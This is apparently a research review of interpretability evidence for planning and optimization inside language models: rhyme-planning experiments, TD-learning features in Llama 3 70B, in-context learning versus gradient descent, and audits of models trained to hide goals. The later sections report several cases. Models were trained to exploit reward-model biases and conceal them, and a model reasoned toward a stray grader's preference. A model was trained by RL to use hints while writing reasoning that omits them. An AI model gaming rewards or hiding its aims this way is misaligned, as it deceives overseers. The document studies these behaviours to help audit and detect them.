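As in the Claude result, only one position worked, but here it was the final token before the output, which is not where a plan would be expected. A word injected there can go straight into the output. Jacopin confirmed that this position isn't special to rhyme by injecting random features. These also tended to have their greatest effect there, although the effect was much smaller.

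A prompt that stops just before the rhyme leaves the model nothing to plan, so he also ran a version in which it had to write the whole last line. He intervened at the newline before that line and collected 8,640 lines across four combinations of model and transcoder, including unsteered lines for comparison. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word "around" became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, as in "Around the town, she went about." The intervention controlled the next word, but the line still ended in the original rhyme. The number of lines with the new rhyme rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, but some of these ended in "around" itself, and the difference was no longer statistically significant after he excluded them.

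All of this depends on having found the right features, so Jacopin ran a last test that used no transcoder. He took pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. He then replaced the newline's whole state at every layer in one poem with the state from the other. The other poem's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines with the replacement and 4 of 1,260 without it. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the experiment was large enough to detect an effect in as few as 1.4% of lines. The newline's state differed between the two poems, so it contained some information about the third line's ending, but the model didn't use that information to choose the rhyme.

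The patching result is convincing for Gemma 2 2B, the only model in which Jacopin could run the test. The feature experiments are weaker evidence about Claude. By Jacopin's estimate, his models were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than Haiku, and their transcoders had between a tenth and a two-thousandth as many features. The Claude researchers found features by tracing a graph back from a completed rhyme, while Jacopin searched for features whose output vectors pointed towards particular words. His search was more likely to find features that write a word than features that represent it in advance. The features he suppressed weren't active at the final token, so he wasn't removing an existing plan there. He therefore says that he did not recover the newline plan, and doesn't claim to have refuted it.

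The first version of *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reported that Haiku's planning site replicated in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. A July 2026 correction says that the site found in these models was the final token and that the newline is inert in them.

The same paper claims to have found the attention heads that carry the planning decision to the output. During the intervention, one head in layer 21 of Gemma 2 2B changed its attention more than any other. The evidence comes from one prompt for each of two transcoders, and in Llama the most affected head differed from prompt to prompt. The correction also weakens the claim, because a decision at the final token is already where the model makes its prediction, so the heads have little distance to carry it. Ma and Rui's evidence about heads is stronger because they transplanted the outputs of particular heads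 and saw the rhyme change, whereas Jacopin mainly measured how much the heads' attention shifted.

### Scale, tools and definitions

Larger models generally rhyme better and show more signs of planning, so size probably explains part of the gap between Haiku and Jacopin's models. It can't explain all of it, because Ma and Rui found no use of the newline in a Llama model with 70 billion weights, while Maar and colleagues found such use in a Gemma model with 9 billion. Both groups found it in Gemma 3 27B. Something about how Google builds or trains Gemma models seems to matter, but neither study identifies what.

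A model that doesn't plan its rhyme at the newline may still plan it at another token, so checking only the newline can miss a plan. Maar and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B uses both the newline and the last word of the first line, and point out that the Claude researchers didn't analyse that word. When Maar and colleagues blocked attention to either token in Gemma 3 27B, the model could still plan its rhyme from the other.

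In Jacopin's tests, the strength of the effect depended more on which transcoder he used than on which model. With one transcoder, choosing a different feature for the same rhyme changed the measured effect from 3.5 times the baseline to more than 33,000 times. The best steering strength also varied by a factor of 25 between combinations. A failure to steer a model may therefore result from a poor choice of feature or strength.

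Studies disagree about whether simpler methods can change a model's rhymes. In his earlier paper, Jacopin tried six methods that did not rely on CLT-based rhyme groups, including average-difference steering and activation patching, and none produced the target word. He concluded that these methods could not detect planning. Maar and colleagues, however, changed rhymes with average-difference steering in every model they tried, and Ma and Rui changed them with patching. The results probably differ because of where and how the researchers intervened. Jacopin worked at what turned out to be the final token and required a particular kind of ending there, while the other groups intervened at the end of the first line and let the model write the rest. Jacopin's revised paper limits his claim to the six methods he tested.

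The remaining disagreement is largely about what counts as planning. Maar and colleagues call it a universal mechanism, present in models from 1 billion parameters upwards. Hanna and Ameisen say that even their 14-billion-parameter model rarely plans several tokens ahead. A model that keeps track of a rhyme and adjusts a short phrase to fit it is a clear success on the first view and a marginal one on the second, but it does much less than a model that chooses "rabbit" as the rhyme and writes the whole line to lead up to it.

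The most informative finding about an internal optimizer may be that planning mechanisms differ between tasks. Hanna and Ameisen found different circuits for articles and couplets, and they describe their models' planning abilities as piecemeal. In Gemma 2 9B, the heads that carry rhyme information contribute little when the model plans the answer to a question. On the fifth question, whether a model uses the same machinery when the target changes, the answer is yes within rhyming, since the same heads can carry different sounds. But there is no sign of a general planner that the model applies to both rhyming and question answering, and its planning looks more like a collection of learned routines.

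Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training might produce so little planning because, during ordinary pretraining, a model always sees the correct previous words, even when it would have chosen the wrong ones. If it fails to predict "an", the training text supplies the word anyway, and the model can still predict "accountant". In reinforcement learning on its own outputs, the model has to continue from its own mistakes, which they suggest may create more pressure to plan. If they are right, results from models trained mainly on ordinary text could understate planning in models with extensive reinforcement learning.

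### What a replication on a large open model would need

Gemma 3 27B is the obvious model to start with, because two groups using different methods found that its newline affects the rhyme. It is still unknown whether Gemma has features for particular candidate words at the newline, as Haiku does, and whether these features shape the whole line. To find out, researchers would need transcoders detailed enough to separate "rabbit" from "habit" and from the sound they share. They would also need attribution graphs to find features by tracing causes back from the finished rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen say such work is rare partly because large models lack open transcoders.

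Researchers should choose poems at random and end each prompt at the newline, so that the model has a whole line left to write. They should then suppress and inject single words at every token, including the last word of the first line. They should try a range of strengths and report actual probabilities, since a millionfold increase may still leave a word too unlikely to appear. Jacopin's experiment showed that they should also check that a line didn't count as a success merely because it contained the injected word.

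Backward planning needs its own test. Researchers could remove the first line and the last word, as Maar and colleagues did, but compare couplets on the same subject with different rhymes. That would show whether the wording depends on the coming rhyme or only on the topic. Running Hanna and Ameisen's test on the same couplets would show how much of the disagreement comes from the methods.

The groups could start without training a transcoder. Jacopin points out that patching works on any model that fits on the available hardware, and suggests looking for the smallest model in which the whole Claude result holds. Researchers could first patch the newline in many large models, then build transcoders and graphs only for those in which the rhyme changes.

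## Learning from reward inside Llama 3 70B

The models that planned rhymes could represent more than one candidate word, but nobody found a separate score used to choose between them. A study of Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, came closer to finding such a score. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) gave Llama simple games in which it had to learn from points. They used SAEs to look for the quantities that a reinforcement-learning algorithm would compute, and found features that resemble estimates of how good an action is and others that resemble the error signal used to correct those estimates.

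Llama's weights don't change during a game, so it can learn only in context, from the record of earlier moves and points in its prompt.

### The temporal-difference error

A player who gets points only at the end of a game has to work out which earlier moves deserve the credit. Temporal-difference (TD) learning handles this by keeping an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward for taking action a in state s. After each move, the learner compares the old estimate with what it has just found out:

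δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here r is the reward for the move, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. The result, δ, is the TD error. It is positive when things turn out better than expected and negative when they turn out worse. The learner then shifts its estimate by a fraction α of the error:

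Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α δ

This version of TD learning, which assumes that the player will choose the best-looking action next, is known as Q-learning.

For example, suppose all estimates start at 0, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. A player picks left, sees an apple, picks right and gets 9 points, which ends the episode. The first move earned no points and led to a state with an estimated value of 0, so its TD error is 0. The error for the second move is 9 + 0 − 0 = 9, which raises Q(apple, right) to 0.9. The next time the player picks left and sees the apple, the error for that move is 0 + 0.99 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.891, and Q(start, left) rises to about 0.09. The first move has now received some credit for points that came later, which would never happen with a "myopic" learner, whose γ is 0.

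### The two-step task

In the study's first game, which the example follows, Llama picked left or right to reach either an apple or an orange, then picked left or right again to get its points. The prompt called it "an optimal reinforcement learning agent" and told it to get as many points as possible. Llama played 100 runs of 30 episodes each, with random moves in the first seven episodes so it would see a range of outcomes. It scored well above chance and often learned the best route, while the version with 8 billion weights did no better than chance.

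Demircan and colleagues then tested which learning rule best predicted Llama's choices. They used the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a rule makes the actual choices more probable. Q-learning scored 2,729, the myopic rule 2,864, and a rule that repeats past actions 5,745, which is worse than chance. In a typical run, Q-learning therefore made Llama's choices about four times as probable as the myopic rule did. This advantage was modest but consistent enough across runs to be statistically clear.

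Demircan and colleagues had already reported these figures in an October 2024 preprint. For the conference version, they also tested a simpler explanation suggested by a reviewer, that Llama looks up the episode with the highest reward and repeats what it did there. Q-learning also predicted the choices better than this rule did.

The researchers trained a separate SAE on the residual stream after each of Llama's 80 blocks (a block is an attention layer followed by an MLP layer). They trained each one on 18,000 activations from the game, recorded just before each choice. Some came from runs in which the rewards or the routes changed halfway through, since such changes produce large TD errors. The feature that best matched the TD error of the Q-learning rule was in block 34, with a correlation of 0.58. It jumped when Llama got an unexpected reward or arrived in an unexpected state. Other features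 tracked the Q-values.

The researchers tested the TD feature in block 34 by setting it to zero before every choice. Llama then scored significantly worse, and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Its choices did not become less like Q-learning when the researchers zeroed the block 34 feature least correlated with the TD error. When they instead multiplied the TD feature by −10, features in later blocks matched the Q-values and TD errors much less closely.

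### Watching another learner, and learning without rewards

In the second task, Llama read the moves of 50 Q-learning programs, each finding its way across a 5-by-5 grid, and had to predict their next moves. A program lost a point for each step that didn't reach the goal and gained a point for the step that did. Llama's predictions improved as it read more and were better with the true rewards than with random ones. Four features, each from a different block, had correlations of at least 0.75 with the programs' TD errors. Switching them off made the predictions significantly worse, while switching off control features had little effect.

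The look-up rule did about as well as Llama on this grid because the programs settled into fixed routes. Demircan and colleagues therefore used a 7-by-7 grid with a new starting point in every episode. The look-up rule stayed near chance, but Llama still learned to predict the moves. This is good evidence that Llama combined information from several routes rather than just copying the best one.

It is weaker evidence that Llama was pursuing reward, because a model can use a Q-learning program's values and errors to predict what the program will do. In a further control, the researchers reversed the sign of every reward, so that ordinary steps earned a point and reaching the goal lost one. This affected Llama's predictions less than removing the rewards altogether. If Llama had expected the programs to seek points, the reversed rewards should have misled it badly. It may have used the rewards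 partly to identify where each route ended.

The third task had no rewards. Llama read a sequence of 401 everyday words, such as "cake" and "horse", produced by a random walk on a hidden network. The network had 15 nodes in three tightly connected groups, and each node had four neighbours, so the best possible accuracy at predicting the next word was 25%. Llama reached 24.3%.

A learner could do this by counting which word follows which. TD learning can build a broader map, called the successor representation, which estimates how often each node will come up in the future from any starting point. The update is the same as before, but it uses visits to a node instead of points. Llama's SAE features correlated more strongly with this map (0.62) than with a table of counts (0.49). They also correlated much more strongly with the map's TD errors (0.60) than with a simple measure of how surprising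 each word was (0.18). Switching off the best-matching feature, in block 64, reduced accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. Random guessing among the 15 words would get about 7%, so Llama kept most of its gain over chance.

The match with the map doesn't require TD learning, because a model could build a similar map by averaging over which words tend to appear soon after each other in its prompt. The match with the TD errors is better evidence of TD learning. Still, this task shows that a TD-like signal can help a model predict text when there is nothing to maximize.

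### Is an error signal an optimizer?

Some readers took the study as mechanistic evidence that language models carry out internal search and optimization. An optimizer that learns from reward needs a signal for how wrong its estimates are, and Demircan and colleagues had apparently found one that affected the model's behaviour. The Q-value features were arguably even more relevant, because if a model estimates the values of "left" and "right" and picks the action with the higher value, it is scoring candidates and choosing between them by score.

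The experiments support a weaker claim. An SAE trained on varied text has to capture the model's activity in general, so a feature that matches a concept is evidence of how the model usually works. Each of these SAEs was trained on only one game. Mostly the state, the recent moves and the points vary within such a game, so it isn't surprising that some feature becomes more active after an unexpected result. Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that their SAEs are specific to each task and wouldn't be suitable for finding such quantities in arbitrary tasks.

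They also chose the features by their correlation with the TD error. Each SAE had at most a few dozen active features, but across 80 blocks that still left many to choose from. The best feature had a correlation of 0.58, so it accounted for about a third of the variation in the TD error. They averaged the error over the last four moves, and chose four partly because it fitted Llama's activations well.

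The intervention is stronger evidence than the correlation, but it doesn't show what role the feature plays. Suppose Llama retrieves what happened after "apple, right" in earlier episodes and has a feature for results that were better than usual. Removing that feature would make Llama play worse, even if Llama never updated a stored estimate. A transformer needs stored estimates less than an ordinary reinforcement learner does, because it can use the whole history before every move. The control feature is also a weak comparison, because a feature unrelated to the TD error may have little to do with the game.

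A stricter test would change the TD feature after a single move. If the signal drives learning, raising it should make Llama more likely to repeat that move the next time it is in the same state, lowering it should make Llama less likely to do so, and a bigger change should have a bigger effect. Researchers could also raise the feature for the value of "left" and see whether Llama picks left. Demircan and colleagues report neither test, and say it is still unclear which circuits produce the TD and Q-value features.

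"Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models" repeats most of its analyses on Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B and finds similar correlations between features and the TD error, but neither model played the two-step game as well as Llama. If a model can have features that match the TD error about as closely and still learn less, such features can't fully explain Llama's learning.

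### Whether language models learn by gradient descent

The TD study is part of a wider dispute about how in-context learning works. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that small transformers trained on regression problems can run gradient descent on the examples in their prompts, but that result doesn't establish whether models trained on ordinary text do something similar.

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, argued that they do. Their starting point was an algebraic similarity. If we leave out the softmax, the effect of attending to example tokens x′ᵢ from a query q is

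Σᵢ (V x′ᵢ)(K x′ᵢ · q) = ΔW q

where V and K are the attention head's value and key matrices, and ΔW adds up one product of two vectors for each example token. A gradient step changes a layer's weights by a sum of the same form, with error signals in place of the V x′ᵢ. On this view, reading examples amounts to temporarily finetuning the model, where finetuning means further training on those examples.

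They compared in-context learning with finetuning in GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights on six text classification tasks. Among the cases that the original model got wrong and finetuning got right, in-context learning got 86% right in the smaller model and 89% in the larger. The two processes also changed the attention outputs in somewhat similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.19 and 0.23, compared with about 0 for random changes.

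The first result is weaker evidence than it seems. On one sentiment task, examples in the prompt raised the smaller model's accuracy from 70.5% to 92.7%, while finetuning raised it only to 73.9%. A method with 92.7% accuracy would probably get most of the cases that finetuning got right, even if it worked differently.

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found a problem with the similarity scores too. Dai and colleagues had rescaled the attention outputs before subtracting the starting point, which left some of that starting point in both differences. Two unrelated random changes could then score 0.25 if they were large enough. With a corrected measure, models with random weights, which can't learn in context, scored about as well as trained ones on several tasks. Deutch and colleagues note that similarity in an untrained model can't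 come from learned mesa-optimization. On a second measure, which compares changes in attention patterns, the trained model scored higher than the untrained one on three of five tasks.

Information also flows differently in ordinary finetuning and in-context learning. In finetuning, the change to a layer depends on gradients from the layers above it, but in a forward pass a layer can use only information from the layers below. A version of gradient descent with the same limit matched in-context learning better, though its similarity scores were still low.

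Theoretical work supports the claim that some transformer weights can simulate gradient descent. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish this from the claim that pretrained models actually do it, and give evidence against the second claim. Gradient descent on a whole batch of examples gives the same result whatever their order. In LLaMA-7B, an earlier Meta model, the order of the examples in the prompt changed the predictions considerably, and more than it changed the results of two order-sensitive training methods.

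They also finetuned LLaMA-7B on the same examples it had seen in prompts and compared the ten most likely next tokens under each method. The tokens from finetuning and in-context learning matched less closely than those from two in-context runs with reordered examples. Finetuning also needed far more data. Its accuracy on a news classification task was 42% with 8 examples and 69% with 512.

This is strong evidence that in-context learning isn't equivalent to finetuning the whole model. It is weaker evidence against the narrower possibility, suggested by the small networks, that a transformer fits some simple internal predictor to its examples. Shen and colleagues finetuned only one layer's value matrix as a stand-in for such a predictor, but they couldn't search every subset of weights. Sensitivity to the order of the examples rules out an exact batch method, but not a rough approximation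 to one.

More recent theory doesn't settle the question either. *Learning without training* (2025) shows that in a simplified setting, the effect of a prompt exactly equals one step of gradient descent, and calls this an existence proof. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the underlying result, which treats the effect of context as a change to the MLP's weights, but leaves models trained on language for later work. The basic move is simple. If context adds a vector c to the MLP's input x, then for the MLP's first weight matrix W,

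W(x + c) = (W + ΔW) x, where ΔW = (W c) xᵀ / ‖x‖²

This holds for any c, including one that carries no useful information. A change in weights counts as learning only if it reduces an error, and the identity doesn't guarantee that. The attention formula doesn't guarantee it either, which may partly explain why untrained models can score well. In September 2026, *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* still described the mechanism of in-context learning as an open question, with Bayesian inference and statistical pattern matching as alternatives to gradient descent.

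### Later work on reward signals

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, studied learning from reward on more open-ended problems. They asked a model to solve a problem, gave its answer a numerical reward, and asked again with all its earlier answers and rewards in the prompt. The answers kept improving, even when the model scored them itself. This optimization happens across written tokens, with the candidate answers and their scores visible in the prompt. The improvement is evidence that models can use scores, but it doesn't show how they do so internally.

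Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, searched for internal scores using probes instead of SAEs. They trained a probe to predict from the residual stream whether a model would eventually get a problem right. The probe worked about as well when it used fewer than 1% of the stream's coordinates, which they call value neurons. Across four models, before the model had written anything, the probe ranked a problem the model would solve above one it would fail only 67% of the time, compared with 62% for ranking by question length alone.

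In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning to solve maths problems, zeroing the value neurons (the top 1%) in a single early layer cut accuracy from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the value neurons changed factual recall by less than 4 points in the one layer where Xu and colleagues tested it. They call this evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may have unusually large activations, which the model might need for many reasons.

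A second probe estimated how much each paragraph of reasoning had raised or lowered the chance of success. It relied on coordinates that Xu and colleagues named "dopamine neurons", after the brain cells thought to signal errors in predicted reward. They then had models write four possible next paragraphs at each stage and kept the one the probe rated highest. Average accuracy across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when they picked at random.

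This shows that the models contained useful information about how well their reasoning was going. But a program outside the model produced the alternatives, compared them and chose one. The gain also suggests that the models weren't already making full use of this information to choose their next steps. Together with the TD study, this result makes it plausible that large models internally estimate success, but it doesn't establish whether they choose among options by comparing those estimates.

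### Learning a task and holding an objective

Even if Llama does run TD learning, its goal of collecting points in the two-step game came from the prompt, and its estimates also depended on the prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes in-context learning as suffering from "long-term memory loss" because the weights don't change. In a new conversation, Llama has no record that the apple was worth 9 points.

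A mesa-objective in the 2019 sense would be more durable, because the weights would have to encode the objective, or at least a tendency to adopt it, so that the model pursued it even when the prompt didn't ask for it. Llama's weights evidently encode some ability to learn from rewards, which is different from a tendency to pursue them. None of these experiments tested whether Llama pursues reward without being prompted to.

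On the five questions, Llama clearly responds to a target, but the researchers changed an error signal, not Llama's representation of the target. The features for action values are some evidence that Llama represents rival candidates. They are also the best available lead on whether it scores them, because a Q-value is a score for an action. The researchers did not intervene on those values, so it is unknown whether they determine the choice.

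The process repeats, since each episode adds to what Llama can use in the next. The comparison with the myopic rule showed that Llama's choices also took account of points that came one move later. But Q-learning chooses a move by looking up a stored estimate of its later consequences, without examining future moves at that point. Confirming the TD account would therefore show that Llama contains a learning algorithm, but not that it plans by comparing possible futures.

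The evidence on whether Llama reuses the same machinery for a new target is incomplete. The feature in block 34 changed much as the TD error did when the rewards changed partway through a game, and TD-like features appeared in all three tasks. However, each task had its own SAEs, so nobody can tell whether the features in blocks 34 and 64 belong to one mechanism or to separate ones. An SAE trained on many games at once could help answer this, especially if some prompts asked Llama to get as few points as possible.

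## A model trained to hide a goal

Llama's aim of collecting points lasted only as long as its prompt. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) put a lasting aim into a language model's weights by training it to exploit flaws in reward models and to keep quiet about doing so. Lindsey and colleagues then used a cross-layer transcoder to trace how this aim affects what the model writes.

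A reward model is a network that predicts how highly people would rate a response. Developers use its predictions as the reward when they train a chatbot by reinforcement learning. If the reward model is biased, the chatbot can score well by giving answers that the bias favors instead of better answers.

### Planting the goal

Marks and colleagues first trained their model on fictional documents about an Oxford study that found biases in reward models. According to these documents, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, political discussions that encourage people to vote, and poems followed by a verse about the poem itself. Anthropic later repeated the procedure on the open model Llama 3.3 70B, using documents that described 52 such biases.

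Marks and colleagues then finetuned the model to act on some of the biases, using demonstrations and reinforcement learning, and held back the others as a test. They also penalized the model for mentioning the biases, so it learned to hide its motives when asked about them. The secrecy is therefore not evidence that the model worked out for itself that hiding its aim would help it.

During this finetuning the model also became more likely to act on the biases the researchers had held back. For example, it added verses about its poems more often, although nobody had trained it to do so. It even became more likely to act on new biases it had only read about in its prompt. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model was following a general strategy of pleasing reward models. Learning the rewarded behaviours by rote wouldn't explain these changes.

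The documents had described the held-back biases, though, including that reward models give high scores to verses about poems. The model only had to connect those descriptions with its own behaviour.

### Features that fire in every conversation

To see how the model made this connection, Lindsey and colleagues trained a 10-million-feature CLT on it. They used only pretraining text, which included the fictional documents but no conversations between a user and an assistant. In this text, one feature fired almost exclusively on passages about the Oxford study or the biases it described.

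They then gave the model 100 short questions and statements formatted as conversations, and the feature fired on all 100. Without that formatting, it fired on only one of the same texts, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. Five other features that seemed related to the biases fired on between 19% and 100% of the conversations, but on at most 3% of the plain texts. Lindsey and colleagues think finetuning tied the idea of these biases to the Assistant, the character the model plays in conversations. The attribution graphs fit this explanation, because the bias features get their input mainly from features for the conversation format and for AI.

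A feature that is always on in conversations can't determine what the model does in a particular one, so that has to come from the context. In one example, a user asked for a one-line poem, and the model wrote it and continued with "And now, a rhyme about this task divine". In the graph for the word "And", the bias features and poetry features jointly activate features for adding something to a finished text, which promote the new verse.

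In another example, a user asked for top law schools. The model listed five and then reminded the user to call 9-1-1 if they witnessed a crime. In other samples from the same point, it encouraged the user to vote. The bias features and features for law together activated features for reporting emergencies and for civic engagement.

The table shows how often each behaviour occurred before and after Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the bias features.

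| Behaviour | Trained directly? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem | No | about 48% | about 12% |
| Mentioning 9-1-1 | No | 42% | 6% |
| Encouraging the user to vote | Yes | 56% | 0% |

These effects on the model's output are large, so the bias features clearly help cause the behaviour. The effects may exaggerate how much the features normally contribute, because Lindsey and colleagues generally push suppressed features below zero. The first baseline also depends on how they measured it, since the model added a verse about 85% of the time in ordinary sampling.

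### A general aim and a fixed habit

The chocolate bias works differently. When a user asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, in one word, the model answered "Chocolate". The bias features contributed only weakly to this answer, partly through features for baking ingredients. Features unrelated to reward models or chocolate, such as those for herbs, provided most of the support by directly raising the probability of "chocolate".

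Marks and colleagues had trained the model to recommend chocolate, and Lindsey and colleagues suggest that this gave it a hardwired habit of mentioning chocolate whenever the subject is food. The model can therefore reach the same answer through its representation of what reward models like or through this habit, which bypasses that representation.

The weaker route could still affect the answer. When the researchers steered against the bias features, the model said "vegetables" instead. A small contribution can change the answer when two options have similar scores. As an invented example, if the habit gives "chocolate" a score of 4 and the bias features add 2, "chocolate" beats "vegetables" at 5. Without the bias features, "chocolate" would have only 4, and the model would say "vegetables".

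Direct training doesn't always produce a habit this strong. The researchers had also trained the model to encourage voting, but it stopped entirely when they suppressed the bias features.

This matters for Wentworth's proposal to make a model safe by changing the target of its search. If engineers replaced the aim of pleasing reward models with a better one, they would probably remove most of the unwanted verses and reminders. But the model might keep recommending chocolate out of habit, at least where no other answer is a close competitor. An observer who saw only the soup answer could not tell which route had produced it.

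### An objective without a search

This model provides better evidence on the first of the five questions, about a target, than any of the language models discussed so far. It represents its aim, and the aim affects its behaviour even in conversations that never mention it. The model also provides good evidence on the fifth question, about reusing the same machinery, because the same features influence what it writes about poems, law and food. Behavioural tests with newly described biases suggest that its aim can also take in new content, although the published graphs don't trace how.

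In the graphs, the aim and the situation jointly activate a behaviour, much as "Dallas" and "capital" jointly led to "Austin". The graphs don't show the model comparing candidates. Stored associations alone could produce this pattern. The model learned from text that reward models give high scores to a certain kind of response in a certain kind of conversation, and finetuning trained it to act on this information whenever it plays the Assistant. When such a conversation comes up, it recalls the response and writes it.

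The law school question comes closest to showing rival candidates, because features for both 9-1-1 and voting were active and the model then usually mentioned one or the other. The 9-1-1 bias applies to conversations about law and the voting bias to political discussions, so if the model had checked these options against what it had read about reward models, we would expect it to prefer 9-1-1. But it encouraged voting at least as often. Direct training on voting would explain this more easily than a comparison would, although law and politics are close enough that the model may have treated the question as about both.

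This evidence supports describing the model as having a learned objective but not performing a search. It resembles the lookup table of chess moves, except that it represents its objective.

The model could still be doing search that the graphs don't show. The graphs hold attention fixed and leave some of the model's activity in error nodes. The CLT was also trained without any conversations, so it may lack features for steps that the model takes only as the Assistant. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model with a known mechanism, that a CLT can turn a circuit with many successive steps into a sum of shorter ones. If that happened here, generating and checking options could look like a direct path from aim to behaviour.

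This reply implies that not seeing a search in the graphs is fairly weak evidence against one, but it gives no positive reason to think a search exists. Stored associations already explain the published results. Lindsey and colleagues say that failing to find a problem using their methods should reassure people only slightly, because the methods could easily have missed it.

Better evidence would come from conversations in which recalling a bias isn't enough to choose a response. For example, researchers could write documents that describe two conflicting biases and state how heavily reward models weight each. They could then look for features that track the expected reward of each response, change those features, and see whether the model switches responses. They could also test whether the model finds new ways to earn a high reward, beyond those it has read about. A model that searches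 might do this, but one that only recalls biases shouldn't be able to.

### Finding the goal without knowing it

Marks and colleagues planted the aim, so their experiment can't show that ordinary training produces one like it. Something similar may arise unplanned. OpenAI asked a model from late in training for a random odd number, and the prompt also contained data that looked stray and described a grader rewarding even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4. But what the model wrote doesn't show whether it had internal features like the bias features.

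Lindsey and colleagues also knew the model's goal before they started. They could recognize the most important feature because it fired on documents about a study their colleagues had made up. Someone inspecting an unfamiliar model would have no such documents. Lindsey and colleagues suggest looking at features tied to the conversation format, which might reveal a model's most ingrained traits. This seems sensible, but an inspector would still have to work out which of them mattered.

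Marks and colleagues tested whether people could find the model's hidden objective without being told what it was. *Open source replication of the auditing game model organism* reports that four teams investigated the model in an "auditing game" and three of them found it. Four teams are too few to separate the value of SAEs from the skill of the people using them, and a team can't repeat the game once it knows the answer.

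Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* avoids this problem by giving the game to AI agents, which can start over any number of times. The agents could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the hidden goal 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its first ideas. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. In one run, an agent using the interpretability tools came to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by chatting with the model.

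Anthropic reports that the interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning. However, it developed and tested the agents on the same game, so the success rates may not carry over to other models. An investigator may also have no access to the training data of another company's model.

### SAEs and simpler tools

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring Russia's interests. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents about it, and all were then trained not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the behaviour.

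With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. SAEs added little for any type of model. The best tools used only the text going into and out of the model. One of them, prefilling, writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. Another makes the model write the user's next message, which can reveal the kind of user that appeared in its training. A third has the model continue plain text outside any conversation. These tools were no better than chat when the agent wrote the inputs itself, but success rates rose to between 51.6% and 58.0% when a second AI model generated many varied inputs.

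SAEs did help in some cases. One model that had learned from documents was biased against AI regulation, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAEs. Features for AI governance and regulation were active, so the agent knew what to ask about. But with each of two of the simpler tools, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same model. In another case, the hidden behaviour was cheating on programming tests by writing in the expected answers. SAE features pointed to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent never made the connection and kept asking general questions about code.

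This is good evidence that SAEs aren't yet the best way for an AI agent to find a hidden behaviour, but weaker evidence about what they could reveal in better conditions. The agent received features from 50 general prompts, which would probably miss a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances. For example, one model gave nothing but praise to users from Anthropic, and none of the tools that look inside the model exposed this. The SAEs were also ready-made for the original Llama, whereas the CLT of Lindsey and colleagues had learned its features from the model with the hidden aim, on text that described the aim.

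The training method also made a large difference. Models taught through documents were easier to investigate, especially those given the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On those models, tools that look inside the model raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training against confessing, these tools did worse on average than chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues took the method of teaching through documents from Marks and colleagues, so the original hidden-goal model may have been an unusually favourable case for interpretability.

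*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with models that keep a secret. One model had learned to answer as if the user were a woman (or a man, in another version) while denying that it knew the user's gender. A second followed an encoded instruction that it refused to reveal. A smaller model then tried to guess each secret. SAEs improved its guesses about both models, but prefilling and making the secret-keeping model write the user's message worked over 90% of the time.

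Cywiński and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the fact that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its activations may contain no trace of the secret. The hidden-goal model was easier in this respect because its most important feature was active in every conversation tested.

The researchers also found that planting a secret in a model can leave artificial traces. In an earlier version of the study, two of their three types of model had trained only on material related to the secret. This skewed the models' activations towards the secret and made tools that examine a model's internals unrealistically effective on one of the two types. The researchers corrected the problem by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. A tool that works on a planted goal may therefore be detecting side effects of the training used to plant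 it.

These comparisons measure whether an investigator can name what a model does. Many of the behaviours, such as flattery, could be simple habits, so finding one wouldn't show that the model contains an optimizer. These two studies also didn't test attribution graphs, which would be more useful for telling a general aim from a habit.

### Looking for what finetuning added

A different approach is to look for whatever finetuning has changed, without guessing the change in advance. Singhal and Kumar tried this in *Believe it or Not* with Gemma 3 1B, a small open model. They used reinforcement learning to make it exploit hints in multiple-choice questions while writing plausible reasoning that never mentioned them. The trained model answered 98% of the questions correctly with hints and 38% without.

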